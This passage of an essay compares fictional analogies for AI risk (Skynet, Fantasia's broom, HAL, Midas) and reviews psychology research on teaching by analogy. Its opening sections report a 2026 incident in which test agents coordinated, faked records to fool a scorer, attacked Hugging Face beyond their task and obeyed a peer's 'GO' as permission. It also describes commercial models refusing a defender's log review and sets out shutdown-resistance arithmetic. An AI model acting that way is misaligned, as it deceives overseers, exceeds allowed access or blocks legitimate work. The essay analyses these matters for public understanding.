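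There were other motives as well. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, mentions agents that joined to find the solution to a particular task or to get passwords for general use. In its August account, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. All of this is based on what the agents wrote while working, which is more reliable than guessing from their actions but may leave out some of their motives.

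Skynet's makers trust it too much, but in *Terminator 2* its operators notice the danger at once and try to shut it down. OpenAI was slower to notice. It had software that monitors agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not turned it on for this test. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. One team had seen an agent using a message board during training in late May, and the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not understand what it meant.

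### What it got wrong

The steps that led to the attack, as both companies and METR describe them, don't depend on the agents having become self-aware or felt anything. Some of what the agents wrote does sound like a machine waking up. For example, one that discovered the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!" and added that it had found other agents. But language models learn to write from human text, and excited people write like that, so the words are weak evidence that the agent felt anything.

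The attack also lacked Skynet's hostility to humanity. The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records that METR examined contained faked entries. The ones METR noticed were small and obvious tests. In every case it saw where agents gave a reason for such tampering, they wanted to deceive the automated scorer. Greenblatt adds that agents only rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. The worst sort of case found was a malicious software change submitted with a misleading description. The agents targeted Hugging Face because its servers might hold clues, which makes the attack more like the paperclip story than Skynet's decision that all people are a threat.

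Skynet fights because its operators try to switch it off. Some of the July agents did nearly the reverse. To find out what the scorer did with a finished attempt, the group needed some agents to hand in their work, which ended their runs, and others to risk their chances of passing. Agents acting as recruiters looked for candidates with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer. A viewer who learned from the film to watch for a survival instinct would not expect this, but an agent that values staying on only as a means to a goal has no reason to keep running when stopping serves the goal better.

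The least accurate part of the name is that it refers to a single mind. Most of the agents were copies of one unreleased model, with perhaps 5 percent of the activity coming from another, but they did not act as one. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way. A few refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another stopped because it reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but it resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It took the post for permission, although no person had given any.

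METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, so a good deal of the danger came from the agents' ability to communicate with each other. The obvious precautions are to keep agents apart and to train them to distrust instructions from unknown sources, and OpenAI says it is working on both. Someone who pictures Skynet is unlikely to think of either precaution, because Skynet is a single system with no other agents to communicate with.

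The defenders also used AI, so the attack was not a fight between people and machines, which Kellman and Bahr call the central theme of the *Terminator* series. Hugging Face used AI to help detect the break-in and to review over 17,000 recorded events. For the review, it first tried commercial models, but their safety rules blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then used a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

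### The Associated Press and its qualification

Kellman and Bahr begin by saying that James Cameron, who wrote and directed the first two *Terminator* films, warned us, and that Skynet now looks more like a forecast. They also cite HAL, the velociraptors that learn to open doors in *Jurassic Park*, and the alien queen that works out how to use an elevator in *Aliens*. Halfway through, they partly retract this, writing that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand" and that Cameron was probably not trying to warn anyone, since legend has it that the idea came from a fever dream.

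The retraction is honest but not very informative. The story describes what happens in the films and says that it hasn't happened here, but leaves out that the agents gave no sign of hating anyone and that they were trying to pass a test. Since it has already described such films as foreseeing technology that becomes "self-aware, strategic and highly problematic", a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI's agents were all three. Its plot summary is also slightly wrong, because it has an army of cyborgs sent back in time, while the first film sends one.

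The film also leads the story away from its subject. Much of the story's second half is about weapons, including Israeli software that helps select targets and an American general's worries about autonomous killing machines. These are serious matters, but their only connection to a model that cheated on a test is that *The Terminator* brings both to mind.

AP's *Skynet Day* (2026), a photo caption, explains the comparison by saying that "popular culture influences how people think". That is plausible, but the caption gives no evidence for it, and a news story can't show whether its nickname changed any reader's opinion of AI.

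### Arguments over frightening stories

Three months before the attack, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* had argued that such stories reveal more about people than about AI. Its best evidence is two stories it checked. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had been telling audiences that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, got past a test meant to keep out robots by hiring a human worker and pretending to be visually impaired. According to the records, researchers had told the model to hire someone and had given it an account and a false name. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, had told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. The essay traced this to an experiment in which researchers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and had let it know how it could copy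 itself.

The same check on the July attack gives a more worrying result. People told the agents to hack and reduced the safeguards, but the agents were given particular pieces of software to break into. Nobody told them to set up a message board or attack a company.

The essay's larger argument is weaker. It holds that people fear machines that want things, but that a machine can't really want to survive unless it has something like a living body to maintain, so nobody needs to worry about an AI deceiving or killing people because it wants to survive. Like Zador and LeCun's article, this is a good reply to the idea of a Skynet with a survival instinct. But the essay and the film both assume that a dangerous machine has to want to live, and the July agents showed no sign of wanting to live when they broke into Hugging Face.

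Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted in the essay, objects to instrumental convergence itself. If you ask a person for a cup of coffee, she says, they don't start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure of getting it. That is true of people, but the July agents went after far more than their tasks called for, though not all the world's resources. Mitchell also warned in the essay that AI systems with access to something like a bank account could do catastrophic harm even if they were only playing a role, and that warning has held up better.

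Critics of the frightening version focused on blame. Fortune (2026) complained that words such as "going rogue" and "escape" suit technology companies, because the public will hold people less responsible for machines that seem to act on their own. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says much the same in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, and adds that basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack. The word "rogue" may have come from the press. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* quotes a BBC headline in which OpenAI says its AI "went rogue", but the company's statement of 21 July doesn't use the word.

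Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, makes the fullest case of this kind. He objects to reports that treated the model "like some silicon serial killer", and cites Mitchell's point that OpenAI's staff could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. He also dislikes METR's language of "workstreams" and "recruiters", which leaves out the company's role. METR omitted that role because its agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour and did not cover whether the safeguards were adequate.

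Ball is right that people were at fault, and OpenAI's August account largely agrees, but that doesn't make the agents' behaviour less of a problem. An off switch is little use to people who don't know they need it, and OpenAI's staff didn't know until six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The film doesn't excuse the makers either. The heroine of *Terminator 2* goes after the engineer whose work leads to Skynet, and he then helps her destroy that work. A journalist could easily use the film to hold OpenAI responsible.

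Replacing the film with a tamer comparison can obscure the fact that a company made the agents. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) suggests thinking of a virus, which can do complicated damage to a body without feeling loyalty or fearing death. This comparison removes the evil mind, but it also leaves out the manufacturer. Ball criticizes Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, for the same omission, saying that Amodei speaks of agents as though they were a natural phenomenon like a virus.

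Other writers thought the resemblance to fiction was a reason to pay attention. Platformer called the newer reports about OpenAI's models "the stuff of sci-fi" and meant it as a warning. One of those reports, from Reuters, described an agent that left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints.

People have also begun to explain AI risk with the attack instead of the film. Drezner had attributed the pull of science fiction to the lack of real examples, and the attack provided one. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, how AI could lead to human extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which nobody can dismiss as fictional evidence. But Ball thought the interviewer should have asked "That's all you've got?", and it would have been a fair question. A listener needs to hear the steps between cheating on a test and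 killing everyone, just as with Skynet.

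## The Sorcerer's Apprentice and HAL 9000 as alternatives to Skynet

A speaker who wants a familiar story without Skynet's androids can choose a different film. Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, did so in a 2017 talk at Google. In the transcript, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), he recalls making fun of people who put the Terminator on every article about AI. A news article quoted the joke next to a picture of the Terminator. He thought Mickey Mouse made a much better picture. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", part of Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), Mickey enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, falls asleep and wakes up in a flood. He chops up the broom, but the splinters turn into more brooms, which keep pouring water until the sorcerer comes home.

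*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) used "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" to warn that a machine may work too fast for people to learn in time that they should turn it off. Wiener's other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. Yudkowsky used the tale's broom as an example in a 2016 Stanford talk, recorded in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Soares drew on that talk for his own, and both added arithmetic to the story.

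### The broom's arithmetic

Soares imagines Mickey's spell as a computer program that gives an outcome 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The broom looks for the action with the highest expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the broom is 99 percent sure that the cauldron is full. It might still be unsure whether there is a leak or whether "full" means slightly above the brim. Its expected score is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0, or 0.99. If another bucket would make it 99.5 percent sure, pouring raises the expected score to 0.995. The gain is tiny, but nothing offsets it, because water on the floor doesn't lower the score. The same reasoning applies to the next bucket, since the broom never becomes completely certain.

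Mickey would score the outcomes differently from the broom. In Soares's slides, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, he also gets 1 point for a full cauldron, but he loses 10 if the workshop floods and a million if someone gets killed, and gains 0.2 if it's funny. By his scoring, a bucket that raises the chance of a full cauldron from 99 to 99.5 percent adds 0.005 points, so it is worth pouring only if the chance that it causes a flood is below 1 in 2,000. The difference between his scores and the broom's is misalignment, and a listener can see that it involves no ill will. Less obviously, the step from 99 to 99.5 percent shows that a machine can work endlessly on even a modest goal if it tries to make success as likely as possible.

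Suppose Mickey tries to stop the broom when the cauldron is half full. The broom will score 0 if he succeeds and expects to score 0.99 if it carries on. With an even chance of being stopped, its expected score is 0.495, so a trick that reliably keeps Mickey away would double it. Even a broom that is 99 percent sure the cauldron is full would give up the last 0.005 by stopping. The same calculation applies to Russell's coffee robot, and it illustrates instrumental convergence.

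Yudkowsky explains the extra brooms in the same way, as backups in case something happens to the first one. If Mickey has an independent 50% chance of stopping each broom, he has less than one chance in a thousand of stopping all ten. The reasoning is sound, but in the film Mickey creates the extra brooms with his own axe, without any planning by the first broom.

Listeners will probably suggest ways to fix the broom, and the two talks discuss several. One is to take off points for every change the machine makes to the world. But a machine that cured someone's cancer under that rule might make sure the patient died anyway, to keep the death statistics unchanged. Another is to give the broom 1 point for shutting itself down whenever Mickey presses a button. Shutting down is easy, so the broom might expect a score of 0.999 if he presses the button and 0.99 if it fills the cauldron, and would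 then try to get him to press it. If it expected a lower score from the button, it would try to keep him away. Yudkowsky describes an attempt to balance the two scores exactly, which produces a broom that acts as if nobody will ever press the button and may delete the button as useless code. In 2017 Soares knew of no method that solved the whole problem.

Yudkowsky admits in MIRI's transcript that arguing from *Fantasia* is the fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence, which he had complained about in 2007. This barely weakens his argument, because the arithmetic does not depend on the film.

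### A goal that nobody wrote down

The broom can mislead people about where an AI system gets its goals. In Soares's version, Mickey writes the goal himself and leaves things out. Engineers train a current system by rewarding some behaviour and adjusting the system until it does more of it, rather than writing its goals line by line. The system may then learn to pursue something that only coincided with the reward during training, like the agent that went to where the coin used to be.

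Soares knows this, and in the talk he compares training to natural selection, which favoured people only for passing on their genes and still produced people who use birth control. He makes the same comparison in Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"* (2018), where he says that Mickey aimed the broom successfully and things still went badly. But he thinks it matters more that nobody understands well how to aim a highly capable system in the first place, a problem that the film he recommends leaves out.

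Someone who knows only the story of the broom may conclude that people just need to word their instructions more carefully. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) encourages this conclusion by describing the danger as AI "doing exactly what we ask". That is a poor description of the July 2026 attack, which nobody at OpenAI had asked for.

The broom's stupidity is also a problem. Today's language models are fairly good at guessing what people mean, and most could infer that Mickey doesn't want a flood. Soares had already answered this point in 2017, arguing that a machine may learn a great deal about what people want and use that knowledge only to pursue a different goal. But the broom can't illustrate this, because it doesn't seem to understand anything. An audience that has just watched it may side with LeCun, who dismissed the idea of a superintelligence with a moronic goal.

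Magic also hides the mechanism. Disney's broom has no program and calculates no probabilities, so Soares has to add both. Wiener notes that magic in such tales is usually literal-minded. Viewers accept this as a rule of fairy tales and don't ask why a machine would behave the same way, so showing the clip without the arithmetic explains very little.

The ending of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is also too comforting. Wiener remarked that a boy who had to search his master's books for the right spell might drown before he found it. Disney's Mickey is still searching, afloat on the spell book, when the sorcerer arrives and sends the water away. The argument for AI risk includes no one who could step in and undo the mistake like this.

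### HAL's conflicting orders

In *Forget Skynet*, an article for the entertainment site Den of Geek, Rojas (2026) argues that HAL, the clever computer in *2001*, is a more useful warning than Skynet. Rojas illustrates ordinary misalignment with a passenger who asks to get to the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver knows without being told that this doesn't mean stealing a car or driving through a playground. HAL's instructions, by contrast, are clear but conflict. It must give the astronauts accurate information while hiding the true purpose of their mission from them.

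| In *2001* (source) | In AI risk (target) |
|---|---|
| HAL must inform the crew and also deceive them | A system gets instructions that it can't all follow |
| HAL learns that the astronauts may disconnect it | A system finds out that people plan to stop it |
| HAL kills to protect the mission | A useful sub-goal: removing whoever could stop it |
| HAL says it is afraid as the last astronaut disconnects it | Nothing |
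| One man gets back into the ship and disconnects HAL | Nothing, because a far more capable system might leave no way in |

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel version, the killings would also settle the conflict between HAL's orders, since HAL would have nobody left to lie to. That is a clearer motive than anything the *Terminator* scripts give Skynet, and it doesn't require hatred. HAL also deceives people who trust it, which the broom never does. Real models can get conflicting instructions too, and CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that short tests can miss how a model behaves when this happens or when it works towards a goal for a long time.

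Most viewers may never have picked up this explanation, however, because the film leaves HAL's motives ambiguous. Rojas takes the clearest statement of them, that HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie" were incompatible, from an early screenplay. The film's director, Stanley Kubrick, gave a different account. He told the interviewer Joseph Gelmis, in *The Film Director as Superstar*, that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it couldn't accept evidence that it made mistakes. He added that most advanced computer theorists expected a machine more intelligent than people to develop fear, love, hate and envy. A listener who has absorbed Kubrick's version will look for danger in a machine's feelings, the same misconception that leads many communicators to drop Skynet.

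The film encourages viewers to think HAL has feelings. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Dennett discusses whether HAL could be guilty of murder and whether it might have gone insane. He points to the scene in which an astronaut tells an interviewer that nobody can truthfully say whether HAL has real feelings, and to HAL's words at the end, "I'm afraid." In the novel, HAL is plainly conscious. A speaker who uses HAL as an example therefore has to tell listeners to set aside its feelings, which are among the most memorable things about it.

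Writers who use HAL also disagree about what it did. Brookings uses it as the model of an AI that obeys too well, in contrast to Skynet, which rebels. Western Sydney University's *AI systems can easily lie and deceive us* also opens with HAL, but says it "chose to defy orders". Both descriptions fit, because HAL carries out the mission it got from Earth and disobeys the astronauts on board. Brookings is wrong to say that stories about obedient AIs aren't stories about rogue ones. HAL is devoted to its mission and is still rogue, because nobody who sent it wanted the crew dead.

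A neat contrast can also lead writers to distort their evidence. Brookings compares HAL to trading programs that set off a market crash and to YouTube's recommendations, and says that such systems eliminated obstacles, including humans, that threatened their goals. The trading programs may have lost people a lot of money, but they didn't remove anyone who tried to stop them. Rojas's real-world example, the attack on Hugging Face, is better because agents there did get around controls. But he attributes the attack partly to persistence. Some agents gave up on tasks they apparently couldn't solve, while others tried riskier and riskier methods. That persistence sounds more like the broom's behavior than like HAL's response to conflicting orders.

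### King Midas

Stuart Russell often explains misalignment with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, treats Midas, the genie in the lamp and the sorcerer's apprentice as one story: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." In his technical version, a system whose goal covers only some of the things it can change will often push the rest to extremes. The broom's goal covers the water in the cauldron but not the water on the floor, so the floor floods. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a household robot that is asked for a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat.

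The Midas myth conveys this lesson quickly, and for people who know it, the name alone may be enough. But no machine in the story makes plans or resists being switched off. Midas ruins himself with a power that has no aims of its own, so the story illustrates a bad goal but doesn't explain why people couldn't correct it later.

Russell goes further than the myth by proposing machines that are uncertain about what people want. That uncertainty could help in the broom's case. Suppose the broom believed there was a 10 percent chance that Mickey minded floods as much as he does in the slides. A bucket certain to cause a flood would lower the broom's expected score by 1 point (10 percent of 10) and raise it by only 0.005, so the broom would stop pouring. It would also have a reason to let Mickey switch it off, because his wanting to do so would suggest that something had gone wrong.

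### Less familiar and less frightening

The broom matches the argument more closely than Skynet does, at least once a speaker has added the arithmetic, but fewer listeners may know it. The speaker has to explain the plot to anyone who hasn't seen *Fantasia*, which uses up some of the time a familiar film would save, but those listeners have no half-remembered version to correct. HAL is a compromise, since many people can picture the red lens and quote the line about the pod bay doors without remembering why HAL kills anyone.

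The broom is also hard to fear. In the slides, Mickey even gets those 0.2 points if the disaster is funny, and nobody dies in the cartoon. The cartoon illustrates a wrong goal and a reason to resist shutdown, but Soares also argues in the same talk that AI may become far more capable than people and that giving it the right goals is difficult. Without those two points, a listener could understand the broom perfectly and still expect only minor harm from AI.

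Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has since told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that the most likely result of building such AI with anything like today's methods is that literally everyone dies. He added that this would not be because the AIs hated people. A speaker can thus use a mild story to explain the mechanism and say plainly how bad the outcome might be.

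Choosing a gentler story doesn't guarantee that people will listen more respectfully. Pinker lists both the Sorcerer's Apprentice and HAL among centuries of scares, along with Frankenstein and the Y2K bug. Someone who thinks AI risk is one more such scare may take the Sorcerer's Apprentice no more seriously than the Terminator.

Nobody seems to have compared how well the stories of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, HAL, Midas and Skynet help people understand AI risk. Soares, Rojas and Brookings argue from the plots and offer no evidence about audiences. A researcher could randomly assign people to one of the stories, then ask them why an unfamiliar AI system might resist being switched off, how much that worries them and which policies they would support. The Sorcerer's Apprentice group might give the best explanations and be the least worried.

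## Electricity taught as flowing water or as a moving crowd

Psychologists have made a similar comparison with electricity. Textbooks often explain electric current as water flowing through pipes, but some people picture a crowd pushing through a passage. In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) examined whether such pictures guide people's reasoning or only supply words for it. Someone who says current "flows" may be thinking about water, or may just be using the normal word. To tell the difference, the researchers needed questions on which the two pictures would lead people to different mistakes.

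They started from a theory that people who hear an analogy carry over relations between things rather than the things' own features, and favour relations that belong to a connected set of causes. A teacher who says that an atom is like the solar system means that light objects circle a heavy one that attracts them, not that the nucleus is yellow and hot. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets, but only its mass helps explain why they circle it, so people carry over only "heavier than". The theory would also explain why listeners carry over Skynet's self-awareness but not the Terminator's leather jacket.

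### Adding a battery or a resistor

The problems involved very simple circuits. A battery pushes current round a loop, and a resistor holds it back. By Ohm's law, the current equals the push divided by the resistance, so a 6-volt battery and a 3-ohm resistor give 6 ÷ 3 = 2 amperes. A second, identical battery or resistor can go in series, one after the other on the same path, or in parallel, side by side on separate paths.

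| Addition | Current | Water picture | Crowd picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery in series | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 amperes | Easy: one tank on top of another doubles the height of the water | Easy: more push |
| Battery in parallel | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 amperes | Easy: tanks side by side leave the height unchanged | Hard: it is unclear what a second source of push would do |
| Resistor in series | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 ampere | Easy: two narrow stretches of pipe | Easy: everyone has to get through two gates |
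| Resistor in parallel | 2 + 2 = 4 amperes | Hard: it still looks like two obstacles | Easy: two gates let through twice as many people |

Beginners tend to assume that more push means more current and more obstacles mean less. This assumption works for batteries and resistors added in series but fails for those added in parallel, where it predicts a current above 2 amperes with the extra battery and below 2 with the extra resistor.

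The water picture corrects the mistake about batteries, because the pressure at the bottom of a tank depends on the water's height, not its amount. A second tank at the same level only makes the supply last longer. The crowd picture corrects the mistake about resistors. One person Gentner and Gentner interviewed pictured a pipe splitting in two and decided that parallel resistors would give less current. When the experimenter suggested imagining a crowd, the same person quickly worked out that two gates would let twice as many people through.

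The water analogy is accurate about resistors. Two narrow pipes side by side let through more water than one, so anyone who understood plumbing would get the right answer from it.

### What the students got right

In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physics compared the current in each of the four circuits with the current in the simple one, then reported what they had pictured. The main result covers only 15 students. Eight had pictured moving objects throughout, and seven had pictured a flowing fluid throughout and could also answer two questions about water. As predicted, the water group did better with batteries than with resistors, and the moving-objects group did the reverse.

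This evidence is weak. The paper calls the difference statistically significant, but its test statistic, 4.53, falls just short of 4.67, the usual threshold for groups of this size. The students also chose their own analogies, so those who pictured a crowd may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In the second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught the analogies to 18 students from the Boston area who knew little or nothing about electronics. Seven read that current is like a crowd of running mice and a battery is like a loudspeaker shouting encouragement. The others read that current is like flowing water and a battery is like a pump (six students) or a reservoir (five). Everyone also learned Ohm's law and had to solve at least four of five simple problems with it. The table gives the share of each kind of answer. On the "scales", students marked how large the current or voltage would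 be instead of choosing between more, equal and less.

| Answer | Mice | Pump | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel resistors: current the same or greater | 93% | 58% | 70% |
| Parallel resistors: current greater (scales) | 71% | 50% | 40% |
| Parallel resistors: voltage the same | 86% | 42% | 50% |
| Parallel batteries: voltage the same | 64% | 33% | 40% |
| Parallel batteries: voltage the same (scales) | 86% | 33% | 20% |

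The mice analogy helped with resistors, as predicted. The 93 percent figure makes the result look stronger because it includes answers that the current would stay the same, and on the stricter measure the difference between the groups could be due to chance. But the prediction that the reservoir group would do best on batteries failed. On the scales, the mice group did significantly better than both water groups.

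Gentner and Gentner found that the reservoirs probably didn't help because the students had little correct knowledge of them to carry over. Asked how the flow changes when reservoirs stand in series or in parallel, the reservoir group got only 35 percent right. Later interviews showed that even among college-educated people, many think the flow is strong near the source and weakens as it goes round, which is the same mistake people make about electric current. But students' knowledge doesn't explain why the mice did help, since the mice group got only 32 percent right on the matching questions about mice. With five to seven people in a group, luck may partly explain the results.

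The failed prediction is a useful warning for anyone who wants to explain AI risk with a film. Nearly everyone has turned on a tap, but few people understand water pressure. Similarly, more people know *The Terminator* than understand it.

### When a good first analogy gets in the way

An analogy can mislead people later even if they understand the familiar thing it is based on. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) studied medical students, who by then needed to know more than their introductory analogies contained. In open-ended discussions, the students revealed several common misconceptions that the researchers traced to those analogies.

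One analogy compares blood vessels to household plumbing. It explains well why a narrow vessel resists blood flow more than a wide one. But blood vessels stretch and the heart pumps in beats, and both affect the flow in ways that have no equivalent in a rigid pipe under steady pressure. Students either ignored these effects or confused them with the effect of width. They thought, for example, that stretchiness mattered because a stretchy vessel can change its width. They made these mistakes even though their courses usually covered all the effects.

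The students knew that blood vessels aren't rigid, but they still used reasoning from plumbing that works only for rigid pipes. The same thing could easily happen with a film. A listener may readily accept that a dangerous AI needs no android body and still expect the danger to take the form of a battle.

Students also compared a failing heart to a balloon that has gone slack from overstretching. The heart gets bigger because it is failing, but the comparison suggests that it fails because it has got too big. Some physicians and popular textbooks also preferred this mistaken explanation.

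Spiro and colleagues don't report how many students made each mistake or describe a comparison group that learned without analogies. Heart failure is difficult, and some students would surely have misunderstood it anyway. Their criticism concerns people who have to go beyond the basics, not beginners, so for AI risk it applies more to an official drafting safety rules than to somebody who asks casually about *The Terminator*.

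They recommend adding more analogies, each correcting something in the earlier ones. Medical students often learn that a muscle fiber contracts like a rowing crew, because tiny arms inside the fiber pull like oars. This gets the arms right but suggests that everything moves in one direction. The next analogy has two crews in one boat, facing each other and pulling toward the middle. But oars slip through water, while the arms in a muscle take hold of something and pull it in. A turnbuckle, a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together, conveys that idea but has nothing like arms, so students still need the rowers. Chinese finger cuffs, the woven tubes that trap your fingers, show that a muscle can stretch only so far. To show that the arms don't all work at once, the last analogy is a galley where someone calls out the numbers of the rowers who should pull.

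The student then combines these into one mental image and focuses on whichever part fits the question. In 1988 Spiro and colleagues had not finished any formal test of this method, though they thought it worked well in informal use. Its obvious drawback is that it takes time, since explaining one muscle fiber requires five comparisons. A speaker on AI risk might manage with two, such as the enchanted broom for a badly chosen goal and HAL for deception.

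### Saying where the analogy breaks down

Most teachers will use one analogy and try to explain it properly. CSUN's *Science Teaching Series* recommends a procedure called Teaching with Analogies, by the education researchers Glynn, Duit and Thiele, which follows the practice of expert teachers and authors. A teaching guide from USC applies the same steps to a cell and a Lego brick. For electricity and water they might go like this:

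1. Introduce the target, an electric circuit.
2. Remind the students what they know about the source, water in pipes.
3. Pick out the features that matter, such as the pressure and flow of water and the voltage and current of a circuit.
4. Match them up: pressure with voltage, flow with current, a narrow pipe with a resistor.
5. Say where the analogy breaks down. Water spills out of a cut pipe, for example, but current stops at a cut wire.
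6. Draw a conclusion about the circuit, such as that a higher voltage gives a larger current.

Spiro and colleagues recommend explicit warnings, as in step five, but suspect that even very detailed ones won't work alone, because in their experience students remembered the core of an analogy and forgot the teacher's caveats. They didn't test this in an experiment, but psychologists have tested warnings more directly with history films. Hearing where the water analogy breaks down also won't help a student who thinks that parallel resistors reduce the current, because the analogy holds there and the student needs a better understanding of water.

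Teachers may also fail to notice which parts of an analogy need a warning. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* examined teaching plans by 75 graduate teaching assistants who had taken a short course on analogies. Most of them used the course's step-by-step tool systematically, but some of their analogies gave humanlike reasons to things that have none, and the plans did not address this. Comparing electricity to a crowd invites the same mistake. One person Gentner and Gentner interviewed called the contents of a wire "little devils" that you can trick into doing work. Few people will take that literally, but the habit is riskier with AI, because people are still trying to find out whether a machine wants anything, and in what sense.

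### Who learns from an analogy

Analogies look very effective when results are averaged over many classroom studies. A Turkish meta-analysis of 54 studies, *Fen öğretiminde analoji kullanımının akademik başarı ve fen dersine yönelik tutuma etkisi*, found that they raised science achievement by about one standard deviation. That would put the average student taught with analogies ahead of roughly 85 percent of students taught without them. Students' attitudes to science also improved, by a little over half that amount. *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education*, which combined 218 studies with 18,051 students, found a similarly large benefit from methods meant to replace misconceptions. Its average is not an estimate for analogies, because building on a familiar idea is only one of the three methods it covers, but it does suggest that teaching can correct misconceptions.

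Analogies help much less when students just come across them in a text. Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, in *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, cite a count of 874 analogies in geology teaching materials, 81 percent of which came without any mapping. A typical one compares magma rising through solid rock to oil rising above vinegar in salad dressing, without explaining how the parts correspond.

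Griffin and colleagues showed 61 students 37 short statements about geology and asked how likely they were to understand a text on each subject. Students who saw the statements with analogies rated their chances at 3.45 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.96 for those who saw them without. No statement got a lower rating with its analogy. Another 54 students then read six texts of about a thousand words each, with or without the same analogies, and took a test. The analogies didn't improve their scores, and scores on two of the six topics were somewhat lower with them, though this may be due to chance. The analogies didn't make these readers more confident either. With or without them, students expected to get about one more question right out of five than they did. A poster from April 2026, *Understanding the Effects of Simple Analogies on Comprehension and Metacomprehension in Geoscience*,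 reports clearer harm, both to comprehension and to students' ability to judge what they had learned.

A film title mentioned in conversation is much closer to the magma and salad dressing examples than to a lesson in which a teacher works through the comparison. If it has the same effect, a listener who hears "like Skynet" will feel more confident that they understand the argument without understanding it any better.

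Explaining the analogy makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In *When Analogies Harm*, Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018) gave some students texts with almost 200 extra words explaining each comparison, and in the first experiment those students scored no better than the others. Readers who judged their own understanding by superficial signs, such as how interesting a text was, were particularly bad at telling which analogy texts they had understood. By contrast, *Evaluating the effects of analogy enriched text on the learning of science* tested explanations of the seasons and of day and night on children and college students. Few of them learned the correct explanation, but those who read analogies moved closer to it and drew fewer invalid conclusions. The paper concludes that teachers can use analogies "without reservation", which is hard to reconcile with the geology results.

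Gray and Holyoak (2021), in *Teaching by Analogy*, a review of the research, conclude that analogies usually help, but some people benefit more than others. People who know the source of the analogy well tend to gain more. Readers who had trouble visualizing understood the El Niño weather system better when a text compared it to letting air out of a balloon. But some studies suggest that analogies can harm weaker students, who have to keep both halves of the comparison in mind. Gray and Holyoak advise teachers to choose a source students understand well and explain fully how it corresponds to the target.

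They also describe an experiment in which students had to work out how to destroy a tumor with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. About 10 percent of students found it unaided. Among those who had just read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads, about 40 percent found it, and about 70 percent did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Many people therefore fail to use a helpful story until somebody tells them it is relevant. A speaker may not need to give that hint about *The Terminator*, because audiences often bring it up themselves.

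### AI risk has no answer key

Gentner and Gentner chose electricity partly because they could define a correct understanding of it. Anyone who doubts that parallel resistors give 4 amperes can build the circuit and measure the current. No similar test can check someone's understanding of AI risk as a whole. Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, for example, would grade the same answer about off switches differently.

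Researchers could still mark some answers right or wrong. For instance, they could ask why the robot in Russell's coffee example would resist being switched off, given the example's assumptions. They could also ask people to explain the argument for AI risk and the main objections to it, and have experts from both sides mark the answers. A high score would show that a listener understood the argument, even if the argument turned out to be wrong.

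A bad analogy for AI is also harder to correct because there are no known answers to check it against. A student with the wrong picture of a circuit can discover the mistake by using an ammeter, but no such instrument exists for someone who trusts the wrong comparison for AI, whether that is Skynet or LeCun's cars. These experiments also didn't measure how an analogy changes worry or support for a policy, since people don't worry about parallel resistors or vote on them.

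## History films in the classroom and the errors viewers remember

Spiro and colleagues suspected that students forget a teacher's caveats. Psychologists at Washington University in St. Louis tested something close to this with history films, which tend to mix accurate facts with invented ones. They gave students a correct text and a film clip that contradicted part of it, and a week later checked which version the students remembered. Explaining AI risk to people who know *The Terminator* similarly sets an accurate account against a vivid film.

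### One false fact in each clip

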